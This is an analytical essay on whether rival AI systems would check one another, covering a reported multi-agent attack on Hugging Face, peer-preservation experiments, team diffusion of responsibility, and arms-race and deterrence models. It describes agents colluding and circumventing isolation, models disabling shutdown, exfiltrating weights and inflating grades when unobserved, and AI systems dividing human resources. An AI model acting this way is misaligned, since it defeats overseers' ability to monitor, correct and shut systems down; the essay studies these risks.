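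The agents also came into conflict. They overwrote one another's work, and one accidentally impersonated another, which led some to sign their messages cryptographically. One agent proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. But most of these conflicts were about how to carry out the shared projects, and they didn't end the attack. It wound down after many of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside the group shut them down, and Hugging Face then locked out the rest.

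AI agents did sometimes restrain one another. One considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the group to approve or veto the idea. Another agent vetoed it as social engineering, meaning the manipulation of a person to get around security, and the first agent obeyed. However, both agents had access to the same message board as the attackers, and the attack continued.

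### What the attack can tell us about rivals

About 95% of the agents involved ran the same OpenAI research model, which the company described as highly persistent. Nearly all the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI. The agents had the same kind of task, many had the same problem with it, and they could communicate freely once they found the board. Apart from their large number, they met nearly all of Drexler's conditions for easy collusion. Their cooperation is therefore weak evidence about how systems from competing companies would behave.

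None of the attacking agents had the job of guarding against the others. The AI systems that helped Hugging Face detect and investigate the attack did have that job, and they seem to have done it. They came from outside the group and had nothing to gain from its success, which is closer to the arrangement Drexler recommends. But the attackers never tried to win them over, so the incident doesn't show whether they would have resisted.

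It does undermine one of Drexler's conditions in practice. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents apart, but the agents got around this within a day without having planned to. Designers of a group of AI critics would have to make sure that the critics really couldn't communicate, which may be difficult if they all need the same software or internet access.

Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a similar case involving another developer. During cybersecurity testing by the UK AI Security Institute, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public websites to coordinate with agents from other test runs. The agents were again copies of one model, but the case suggests that the problem isn't unique to OpenAI's training.

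The investigation was also limited because the records were so long that the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, though agents running that model had joined in the attack. They found that it made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. They saw no sign that it had lied, but weren't confident that they would have noticed. People who use AI to monitor AI will often have this problem, especially if the best available monitor is closely related to the system being monitored.

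OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published report, although the researchers say they note any removals important to their conclusions. Wijk and colleagues add that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators in future, but they stand by their findings.

### Protecting another model from shutdown

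An AI system might also fail to oppose another because it treats the other as a colleague. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, would protect another model that was about to be shut down, a behaviour they call "peer-preservation".

The experiments were set at a fictional AI company. In one scenario, the model had to mark 20 answers from another model, and the answers were bad enough that honest marking would get the other model shut down. In a second, the model could also edit the file that controlled the shutdown. In a third, it had to move recent files off a server that was about to close, but the other model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) were too old to qualify. Nobody asked the model to protect the other one. It only read about how well the two had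 worked together, either in company records or in its own stored notes.

All eight models protected another model in at least some cases. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a model it had worked well with in 99.7% of trials. Gemini 3 Pro copied the other model's weights to another server in up to 97% of trials. Some models graded the other model honestly when they thought people were monitoring them and inflated its marks when they didn't. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more open and often refused the task, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the other model deserved an appeal.

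The company records gave each pair of models a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10, which let the researchers compare good, mixed and bad working relationships. Models protected the other model most after a good relationship, but still gave some protection to one that had been uncooperative. Most models also protected themselves more when another model was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of trials with another model present, compared with 1% without one.

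Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the instructions didn't stress the importance of finishing the task. Researchers at Google DeepMind had found that such language caused much of the self-preservation in earlier experiments. Song's team doesn't know what causes the behaviour. The models may have been playing a role, copying patterns in human text, or applying what they learned about harm in safety training too broadly.

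Critics think the study made the models sound too human. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports a suggestion that the models' apparent loyalty is a statistical imitation of human social behaviour. It also quotes Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute, who prefers to say that models are "just doing weird things" that researchers should try to understand better.

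*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a later replication, supports a less dramatic interpretation. It repeated the main experiments on five of the models and mostly found the same pattern, in which models protected peers more when their past relationship was better. The rates of protection matched the original results less consistently. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the original figures, but Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results when it retested Gemini 3 Flash, possibly because Google had changed the model.

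The replication then replaced the other AI model with a human employee who would lose their job after a low mark. Across the four models tested, protection of the human didn't differ significantly from protection of the AI. If models are as willing to cheat for a human colleague, loyalty among machines is a poor explanation for the cheating. They may be too lenient towards anyone they have worked with, although that would still make them bad inspectors.

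More capable models won't necessarily be more protective. Within one family of Qwen models, smaller models generally protected others more than larger ones did. More time to reason increased the behaviour in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. In 99% of the Kimi K2.5 cases that the replication examined, the model's reasoning included both an acknowledgement that its action conflicted with its instructions and a justification for the action. So failure to notice the rules doesn't explain the behaviour, at least in that model.

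There is also evidence that AI systems can mistreat one another. *Coercion and deception in AI to AI management* reports that when researchers made one AI agent the manager of another, all the models not made by Anthropic showed high levels of coercion towards their subordinates. These models were also more likely to recognise that they were being tested. A model's role may therefore strongly affect whether it protects or pressures another.

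The inspecting model in these scenarios had nothing to gain from the other's shutdown, whereas a rival would. The results are therefore more relevant to AI systems that people use to monitor other AI systems than to rivals. Developers could reduce the effect by choosing monitors that have never worked with the systems they check, which also fits Drexler's advice to avoid a shared history. But some models protected even those that had been uncooperative, so a monitor without a shared history could still be too lenient.

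### Getting agents to check one another

AI systems can also fail to check each other even when they aren't colluding or loyal to each other. People are often less likely to help in an emergency when others are present, because each can assume that somebody else will act. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*. Srinivasan and colleagues looked for it in teams of AI agents.

In their main experiment, the agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them to meet the safety goal. Even if it treated no one else, the average cost would be $1,445, so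 the agents could not fully meet both goals.

In some runs, a single agent did the whole job, while in others a manager divided it among eight agents running the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was about 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 but about 1 point for the less capable Sonnet 4.6. In a second experiment, on recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's behaviour alone, or in one kind of team, may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour in another kind of team.

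Agents in the teams were less likely to test the complete program, and so less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they were more likely to ignore it, excuse it or leave it to another agent. Each agent tended to stay within its own part of the job, which is usually what people want, but here it meant that none of them took responsibility for the whole job.

The researchers tried several ways to get the agents to check one another. The table gives estimates for the sepsis task across five Claude models. The last column shows how much of each improvement came from agents testing the program, finding the harm and trying to fix it.

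| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team | Share explained by testing, finding and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points (could be chance) | 74% |
| Team with written safety requirements | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with both a lead and written requirements | 32 points | 62% |

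Having the agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. Appointing one of the eight agents as safety lead, responsible for the safety of the finished program and allowed to change any part of it, worked much better. The written requirements seem to have worked by making each agent more cautious in its own part.

These results fit the Hugging Face incident quite well. Many of those agents noticed that something was wrong, but none had the job of stopping it, and some explicitly decided that reporting it wasn't their task. If OpenAI had made certain agents responsible for reporting misconduct and given them a direct way to contact staff, at least one might have reported it. People may therefore get more protection from systems with a clear duty to check others than from rivals that merely have different goals.

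The evidence for diffusion of responsibility is weaker in the news experiment because the agents' failure to test and fix the program consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. In a third experiment, in which agents wrote proposals for consulting clients, an independent ethics lead made a team of Claude Opus 4.1 agents behave better than a single agent. The lead was outside the normal chain of command, which may matter if a manager's instructions are part of the problem.

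All the models came from Anthropic, and no agent in these teams had a goal that conflicted with the others'. The safety leads had to notice and correct mistakes, but nobody tried to talk them out of it. In July, recruiters on the message board persuaded reluctant agents to give up their own tasks, and a safety lead in that group would probably have come under the same pressure.

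## What an arms race between similar systems would settle into

If rival AI systems are about equally strong and oppose each other, they might reach a stalemate, or one might eventually get far enough ahead to win. Economists and political scientists have several models of such contests, but they developed them for states and companies, and each model relies on at least one assumption that may not hold for AI systems.

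*The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) distinguishes two meanings of stability in an arms race: armament levels off, or nobody has a reason to attack. Two rivals could stop building weapons while a surprise attack still looked tempting, or keep building for decades without a war.

### When armament levels off

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. His arms-race model became widely known only after his death, when *Arms and Insecurity* appeared in 1960. It consists of two equations:

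d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

Here *x* and *y* are the two sides' levels of armament, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which those levels change over time, *t*. *k* and *l* measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's arms, while *a* and *b* measure how much the burden of existing arms restrains the first and second sides. The last terms, *g* and *h*, are grievances, which make a side arm even against an unarmed opponent.

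Armament settles at a fixed level if restraint outweighs reaction, meaning that *ab* is greater than *kl*. Otherwise, as long as both sides have some grievance, it grows without limit. For AI systems, we can think of armament as the computing power they set aside for attack and defence. If two identical systems each have a grievance *g* of 2 units a month and a restraint *a* of 0.5, and their reaction *k* is below 0.5, each settles at *g*/(*a* − *k*), or 2/(0.5 − *k*), units.

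| Reaction to the rival (*k*) | Where each system settles |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 units |
| 0.4 | 20 units |
| 0.45 | 40 units |
| 0.5 or more | No limit |

Small changes in suspicion matter a lot near the threshold, and so does the number of rivals. Smith notes that three countries can have an unstable arms race even if each pair would be stable alone. In the first row of the table, a third identical system would double each system's total reaction to 0.6, above its restraint of 0.5, so armament would never level off. Drexler wanted many systems because that makes collusion harder, but many rivals could also make an arms race worse.

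Slow reactions can destabilise a race too. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (Faria and Martynyuk, 2026) adds a delay between a change in armament and both sides' response to it. For two identical sides, the race is stable if the delay is shorter than π/(2(*a* + *k*)). With a restraint (*a*) of 0.5 and a reaction (*k*) of 0.3, the limit is about two months. If the delay is longer, each side keeps responding to old information, and armament swings up and down instead of settling.

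Machines might not avoid this problem by reacting quickly, because the limit on delay shrinks as both systems build up and cut back faster. At ten times the speed, it falls from two months to about six days. Machines that made all their own decisions might stay within that, but the race would become unstable if a human committee took two weeks to approve each change. Faria and Martynyuk conclude that beyond the limit peace is impossible even if both sides want it. That goes further than their mathematics, since large swings in armament aren't the same as a war.

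The evidence for Richardson's model is weak even for states. He tested it on the military spending of the two alliances that fought the First World War, which grew roughly exponentially from 1908 to 1914. Smith points out that spending could also grow this way for purely domestic reasons, such as pressure from arms manufacturers. Later studies found little evidence of stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan seemed to fit the model from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both countries acquired nuclear weapons.

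Richardson said his equations describe what people would do "if they did not stop to think", but a capable AI system would presumably think about where the race was going. The model's assumption about restraint is also doubtful. A paperclip maker has some reason for restraint, because a computer that it uses for defence makes no paperclips. But the same computer might also do research that increases the system's resources, which would partly replace those used for arming. Smith cites Brito and Intriligator's argument that Richardson's approach no longer works when each addition to a side's strength brings a larger return than the last. Such a race might settle at either a high or a low level of arms, and an arms-control agreement could move it from the high level to the low one.

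### How much two rivals would waste

Richardson's rivals follow a rule, whereas those in a model by the economist Gordon Tullock choose how much to spend. In his 1980 essay *Efficient Rent Seeking*, two rivals compete for a prize worth *V*. One spends *x* and the other *y*, and neither gets its money back. The first wins with probability *x*/(*x* + *y*), so its expected gain is

*Vx*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*

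Suppose a system spends *x* and its rival spends *y* to win a prize worth *V*. The system should keep spending until one more unit raises its expected winnings by one unit, which happens when *Vy*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1. If the rivals are equal, *x* = *y* and each spends *V*/4. Together they spend half the value of the prize, and each still has only an even chance of winning it.

For a prize of 100, both spend 25 and expect to gain 25. If they agreed to spend only 5 each, both would expect to gain 45. But either could then secretly raise its spending to about 17, giving it a 78% chance of winning and an expected gain of about 60. So they need a way to enforce the agreement.

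With ten equal rivals, the total spending is 90 and each expects to gain only 1. The waste also grows if small differences in spending have a larger effect on who wins. Tullock represented this by raising *x* and *y* to a power, *r*, in the formula for the chance of winning. Two equal rivals then spend *rV*/4 each, so when *r* is 2 their combined spending equals the value of the prize. When *r* is above 2, spending never settles at a steady level. Each rival would try to outbid the other until one did better by giving up. The winner would then cut its spending, which would draw the loser back in. The all-or-nothing results on Zero Energy suggest that some contests between AI systems could be this one-sided.

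Modest goals reduce the waste. If one system values the prize at 100 and the other at 25, the first spends 16 and the second spends 4. But the modest system wins only 20% of the time, so it does less to hold back the ambitious one.

The assumption that all spending is wasted is too pessimistic for some kinds of defence, such as repairs to widely used software. But *V*, the difference in value between winning and losing, could be enormous for a system that expects the winner to delete the loser.

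Rivals also have to decide how much risk to take. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a normal strategy and a faster, less cautious one. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose the first country to build AGI gets a payoff of 100 and the second gets 40. If both choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of being first, but a country that accelerates alone is first 80% of the time. If the winner accelerated, its AGI is more dangerous, which lowers both countries' payoffs by 15. The table shows one country's expected payoff.

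| | The rival is careful | The rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 70 | 40 |
| It accelerates | 76 | 55 |

Each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and get 55, although both would get 70 if they were careful. If the loss from the danger is 30 instead of 15, accelerating against a careful rival yields 64, which is less than 70, so two careful countries have no reason to change. But if both are already accelerating, each gets 40 and would get only 28 by slowing down alone. With these figures, a race that has started continues until the loss reaches 90, because most of the danger remains as long as the rival is racing. Abraham and colleagues similarly conclude that countries may still accelerate when the risks exceed the benefit of being first, although cooperation becomes more stable.

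AI systems could face the same choice between speed and caution as human developers when they build their successors. A system that rushed might produce a successor that didn't share its goals. It could therefore want a slower race but, like a human developer, find it hard to slow down alone.

### Why equal systems might not stay equal

Tullock's rivals compete once, but AI systems would keep improving. Suppose two systems start equal, and one grows by 12% in each period while the other grows by 10%. The ratio of their strengths rises by a factor of 1.12/1.10, or about 1.8%, each time. The number of periods before one is twice as strong as the other is

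ln 2 / ln(1.12/1.10) ≈ 38.5

so it is more than twice as strong after 39 periods. If a period is a month, that takes just over three years. It is ten times as strong after 128 periods. If the growth rates were 60% and 50%, it would be twice as strong after only 11. Whether double the strength is a decisive advantage depends on how costly defence is compared with attack, but any constant difference in growth eventually produces a lead of any size.

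So something has to keep the systems close together, and copying may be the most important candidate. Suppose that in each period the slower system grows by 10% and also closes 5% of the gap by copying or stealing the leader's methods. The leader's strength then settles at 1.4 times the slower system's. If the slower system closes only 1% of the gap, the ratio settles at 3. If the leader keeps everything secret, the ratio grows without limit.

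In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney question whether any country would get far ahead, partly because rivals could copy its models. They thought China was only about six months behind the United States and could very likely steal an American model. Better security would protect developers from theft, but it would also remove one of the things that keep rivals equal.

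The doubtful assumption here is that growth rates stay constant. Growth may slow when a leader runs short of chips or electricity, giving others time to catch up. Or the leader may use its AI systems to do AI research, so its lead speeds up its growth. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article argues that a small gap in time could then become a large gap in capability.

### Why the weaker side might attack first

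A system that is falling behind doesn't have to fight if it can trust its rival to treat it well later. The political scientist James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why this trust may be missing, and Robert Powell developed the idea in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006).

Suppose two systems both want a prize worth 1, and a war would cost each of them 0.1. Each would have a 50% chance of winning a war now, but one is growing faster, and the other's chance will later fall to 20%. If the declining system attacks now, it can expect

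0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4

If the declining system waits, the stronger system will expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from a war. It won't accept less than that in a settlement, so the declining system will get at most 0.3. The declining system therefore does better to attack now.

Each system expects 0.4 from fighting, and the war would waste the remaining 0.2, so both would gain from any division that gave the declining system between 0.4 and 0.6. The rising system could promise it 0.45, but once the rising system was stronger, it would do better to break the promise. The declining system can foresee this, so the two can go to war even without hatred or misunderstanding.

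In general, the declining side attacks if its chance of winning will fall by more than the combined damage war would do to the two sides. Here its chance falls by 0.3 and the damage adds up to 0.2, so it attacks. It would wait if its chance were to fall only to 0.35, or if war did 0.2 of damage to each side.

The example assumes that the balance changes in a single jump. If the declining side's chance of winning fell by one percentage point a month, the rising side could make small concessions along the way, and both would usually prefer that to a war. Powell found that large, rapid shifts are the dangerous ones. Slow compounding is therefore less likely to start a war than the sudden breakthrough that worries Bengio, provided the other side learns about it in time to attack.

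An attack can also be tempting when neither side is growing faster, if striking first gives an advantage. Suppose each side again loses 0.1 by going to war and expects 0.5 from peace. If the side that strikes first wins 55% of the time, striking first is worth 0.45 and being struck first is worth 0.35. A system should then attack only if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival is about to. If the side that strikes first wins 59% of the time, a 6% chance is enough. Each system also has more reason to suspect the other because it knows they are both making this calculation.

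Foresight Institute's *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS* points out that even if an AI takeover is impossible, others have a reason to strike first if they believe one might happen. Rival systems could make a first strike less useful by keeping backup copies in many places, so that neither could disable the other with one attack. But those backups would also make it harder for people to shut either system down.

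### Could machines make promises that states can't?

The declining side attacks because it can't rely on the rising side's promise of restraint. A government can't stop a later government from breaking such a promise. An AI system might be able to make a more reliable one, because its future behaviour depends on a program that others could inspect.

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how this could work in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma submit programs, and each program can read the other before it acts. A player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, they cooperate. Neither gains by submitting a different one, since the other player's program would detect the difference and defect. So the players can cooperate even if they meet only once, which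 is normally very hard.

In the example above, the rising system could show its rival a program that will hand over 0.45 of the prize however the balance of power shifts. But nobody can reliably tell from the weights of a present-day AI system whether it would keep such a promise. Checking that two programs are identical doesn't require understanding either one, but rivals with different goals won't have identical programs. The declining system would also have to be sure that the program it inspected controls the other's resources, and that no copy without the promise existed elsewhere.

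Inspection is also dangerous, because a system that reads its rival's code may learn how to attack it. In the earlier example, that could raise the advantage of striking first from 55% to 59%. AI Prospects' *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* suggests checking compliance with objective benchmarks that don't expose how a system works. These would be safer but would probably reveal less about what a system would do once it was much stronger. A system could also run its rival's program through thousands of simulated situations, which no state can do with another's government. The rival might recognise the tests, though, as current models often do.

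The systems could instead build a joint successor that pursues both sets of goals, then hand all their resources to it. They would no longer have to rely on each other's promises, because neither would remain as a separate party with its own interest in breaking them.

They would have to design the successor's goal carefully. Suppose a declining paperclip maker and a rising pi program agree to split their electricity 45 to 55, and each unit produces either one paperclip or one digit of pi. If the successor maximises 0.45 × paperclips + 0.55 × digits, it will use all the electricity to compute pi, because each digit counts for more than a paperclip. If it maximises paperclips⁰·⁴⁵ × digits⁰·⁵⁵, it will use 45% of the electricity for paperclips, as agreed. Even then, each side would have to check that the other hadn't tampered with the successor or kept something back.

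Developers can currently retrain or replace their AI systems, so a system's promise has little credibility unless it also binds the developer. AI systems may eventually make more credible commitments than states do, but mostly when people can no longer change them.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Rivals that can't trust one another's promises may try to maintain the balance with threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to do this. They argue that no great power would allow a rival to build a vastly more powerful AI system, because the rival could either use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and the prospect of sabotage would discourage states from starting one.

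"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a standoff in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The parties are states, though an AI system that expected a rival to overtake it would have similar reasons for sabotage.

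States would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities. Each step would give the rival a chance to back down. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, note that the largest data centres give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground, and that states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends inspections, negotiations over which projects are unacceptable, and building data centres away from cities.

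States have sabotaged rivals' nuclear programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) mentions Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's programme and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. It argues that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could sabotage it, but adds that states could improve both abilities.

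### Objections to MAIM, and the replies

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work and argue that MAIM lacks or may lack them. For example, a country knows when missiles are coming and who launched them, and it will have enough missiles left to retaliate. But it can be hard to detect an AI project or trace a cyberattack.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM relies on prevention, not retaliation. A state doesn't need to survive a first strike to sabotage a project, and a developer that fears sabotage may be deterred even if it would never learn who was responsible. This answers about half the list. But to prevent something, a state still has to recognise it in time.

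That may be difficult, because AI improves in small steps and no single step has to look like an act of war. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that a recursion is close to the last moment when a rival could react, and that it might be over before the rival did. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years, and that states could agree on earlier limits if they had inspections. They also think that vague limits can deter. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would lead to nuclear retaliation, yet no one has taken down its power grid.

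The power grid is a favourable example because an attack on it would be rare and obvious. Developers train AI models all the time, so a vague threat gives them much less guidance about what to avoid.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold warns that spies who can count chips and data centres may still miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 because the company had needed much less computing power than they expected. Spies may also mistake a harmless project for a dangerous one.

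False alarms could be common. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a rival has a dangerous secret project in one year out of 100. Spies detect it 90% of the time, but they raise a false alarm in 5% of the other years. Over 1,000 years they would detect nine real projects and raise about 50 false alarms, so about 85% of their warnings would be wrong. A state that thought its survival was at stake might still attack on such a warning.

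Hendrycks and Khoja rightly reply that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence. They add that it would exist without MAIM, which at least recommends inspections. But Abecassis points out that the proposal is partly circular, because a state is supposed to get inspections by threatening to sabotage projects that it can't identify without inspections. The state could start with ordinary spying, as Hendrycks and Khoja suggest, although Arnold thinks spying might increase tensions.

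It is also unclear how well sabotage would work. According to Abecassis, Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably damaged only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. An AI developer could restart from a saved version of its model. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but did not stop them.

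Even sabotage that usually works might not deter states from trying. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, pointed out that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Suppose success is worth $100 billion to a state and an attempt costs $10 billion. If sabotage stops 80% of attempts, an attempt is still worth $20 billion on average, or $10 billion after subtracting its cost. Unless the state also feared further punishment, sabotage would have to stop more than 90% of attempts to make giving up the better choice.

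Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM would be useful even against a state that refused to stop, because the state would have to spend money protecting its project, which would reveal its intentions. Sabotage could also help keep rivals equal. In the compounding example, reducing the leader's growth from 12% to 10% would stop it from getting further ahead. Abecassis's objection is therefore stronger if the aim is to prevent superintelligence than if it is to prevent a monopoly. But two equal rivals could still both build misaligned systems, a danger that *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also recognises.

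A state might also be afraid to carry out its threats. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might prefer risking American domination to launching one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence over a race, but warns that if developers made their projects very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

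Threats can still have some effect even if nobody wants to carry them out. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, recalls the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies in a room full of petrol, each holding matches. Neither can credibly threaten to light one, but each can behave in ways that make an accident more likely. The lower steps of MAIM's ladder might put pressure on a rival in the same way, but only by creating a real risk of disaster.

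Some of MAIM's critics would rather make falling behind less dangerous for a state. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience. The commitment model supports this approach, because the declining side would no longer have a reason to attack if better defences meant its chance of winning would fall only to 35% instead of 20%. But resilience takes time to build, and would help little against a rival with a decisive advantage.

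MAIM would probably work less well against AI systems that already exist than against projects to build them. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running a copy, so a system might still be running elsewhere after a rival destroyed the data centre where it was trained.

### Four ways the race could end

The models suggest four possible end states.

| End state | What would sustain it | What could end it |
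|---|---|---|
| Stable deterrence | Every side expects to lose more from an attack than it could gain | A false alarm, a sudden breakthrough or a new first-strike advantage |
| Endless costly rivalry | Copying or sabotage keeps the sides close, and neither can trust the other to stop | One side pulls ahead, or both find a way to make binding promises |
| Breakout by one side | A decisive advantage | Very little, unless the winner loses control of its own successors |
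| A bargain | Each side can check that the others are keeping their promises, or nobody is able to break them | Undetected cheating, or a change that the agreement didn't foresee |

Deterrence and costly rivalry can occur together. The United States and the Soviet Union deterred each other for decades while spending heavily on new weapons. Only deterrence is a stalemate in the strict sense, because in a costly rivalry one side might still gain from an attack if it found a good opportunity.

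Small risks of deterrence failing add up over time. If deterrence has a 1% chance of failing each year, it is more likely than not to fail within 69 years. AI systems might go through crises much more often than governments do. If they had one every week, each with a 1% chance of ending in war, war would be more likely than not within 69 weeks.

So it matters how easily the rivals could move from deterrence to a bargain. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance that one side breaks out and a 3% chance that they reach a permanent agreement. The race then has a 75% chance of ending in agreement. If an agreement is only half as likely each year, that chance falls to 60%. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly see MAIM as something that has to last for some years, until states can set up a more stable system with proper verification.

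AI Prospects describes a bargain in which rivals might use AI to verify compliance, look for arrangements that benefit them all, and later move from offensive weapons to defensive ones. The best time to agree may be while the sides are still about equal. In the commitment example, war is worth 0.4 to each side at the start, so both would gain from any binding division that gives each at least that much. After the shift, the weaker side expects only 0.1 from a war and has to accept whatever the stronger side offers above that.

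## Whether a stalemate between machines would protect people

AI systems in a stalemate have nothing to gain by attacking each other, but they might still gain by overpowering people. Suppose two AI systems each have a strength of 100, while humans, with no AI of their own, have a strength of 5. A war between the systems would ruin both, but either could easily take what humans have. Each would object if the other took everything, because that would upset the balance. They could avoid this by dividing what humans have, as Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland. Those three powers kept a rough balance among themselves, and by 1795 Poland no longer existed as a state.

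Bengio points out that people and countries can make deals only when neither side is confident enough of defeating the other. Two evenly matched machines meet that condition, but humans and a superintelligent machine might not. Whether a stalemate between machines would protect people therefore depends largely on what people could still offer the machines or threaten them with.

### Species that put up with each other

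Brennan-Marquez expects powerful agents to settle for less than destroying each other, and takes many examples from animals. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander near their young, which the wolves could easily eat. The leading explanation is that the wolves keep other predators away and the monkeys help the wolves find rodents, which are easier to catch. A wolf that ate a young gelada might lose many later meals.

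Bees are a better comparison than geladas for humans facing a much stronger machine, because geladas and wolves are fairly evenly matched. People could wipe out bees but protect them because bees pollinate crops. Brennan-Marquez also thinks people don't trade with ants, which could do useful work in very small spaces, mainly because the two can't communicate. AI systems can talk to people, so they would find more opportunities to trade. A system that wanted rare orchids, for example, might pay people to look for them instead of building robots.

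But bees are safe only while pollination is expensive to replace. Horses were useful too, and their numbers collapsed after tractors and lorries did their work more cheaply. A system that hired orchid hunters would likewise have reason to keep them only until robots could do the job for less.

Brennan-Marquez adds that the stronger species usually ignores the weaker one, as people ignore plankton, and that only a small share of such relationships end in catastrophe. That share is a poor guide to what machines would do, because people mostly leave plankton alone when they want nothing that would harm it. The record is much worse when the stronger species wants the same land or food as the weaker one, and those are the relevant cases. Brennan-Marquez accepts that human indifference has badly harmed many rainforest species. Machines that sought land and electricity might treat people the same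 way.

People may be useful to machines and still have no say in their own future. Brennan-Marquez suggests that machines might "farm" people, and that this could be comfortable, as domestication has been for Bengal cats. Such an arrangement would be far better than extinction, but still domination if people couldn't reverse it.

A stalemate could get people better terms. Suppose human maintenance work is worth 10 to each of two AI systems and costs people 2 to provide. A single system could offer barely more than 2, because people would have no other customer. Two systems that were short of labour would bid against each other, and the price could rise towards 10. However, they might agree to keep the price down, or to take the labour by force.

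### Keeping a share of the power

People could also take part in the stalemate through AI systems they control. Even a small share of the total strength might then give them a lot of influence. If two autonomous rivals each have 45% of the strength and human-controlled systems have 10%, either rival could defeat the other with human help, so both have a reason to offer people something.

Suppose the rivals grow to 450 and 430 while the human-controlled systems stay at 10. The gap between the rivals would be 20, so human help would no longer change who wins. To keep their influence, people would need systems at least as strong as that gap, which could grow large even if the rivals stayed close in percentage terms. The rivals could also combine against people, as in the earlier electricity example.

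Rival AI systems might hesitate to overthrow humanity together, because each would then have to live with partners that had just shown how ruthless they were. A system might prefer human courts and markets, which already work. It would have less reason to hesitate if the machines had found a reliable way to enforce promises among themselves.

### Making trade worth more than war

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving AI systems legal rights so that they have more to gain from dealing with people. They consider systems roughly as capable as humans, with goals that partly conflict with ours. The law now treats such a system as its developer's property. A developer would want to replace a system that shares 40% of the developer's goals with one that shares 80%, and the police and courts would take the developer's side. Since the system expects people to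 switch it off whether or not it attacks, punishment wouldn't deter it from attacking.

Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a game in which humans and AI each choose whether to attack. The table shows one side's payoff.

| | The other side attacks | The other side leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
| It attacks | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| It leaves the other side alone | 0 | 3,000 |

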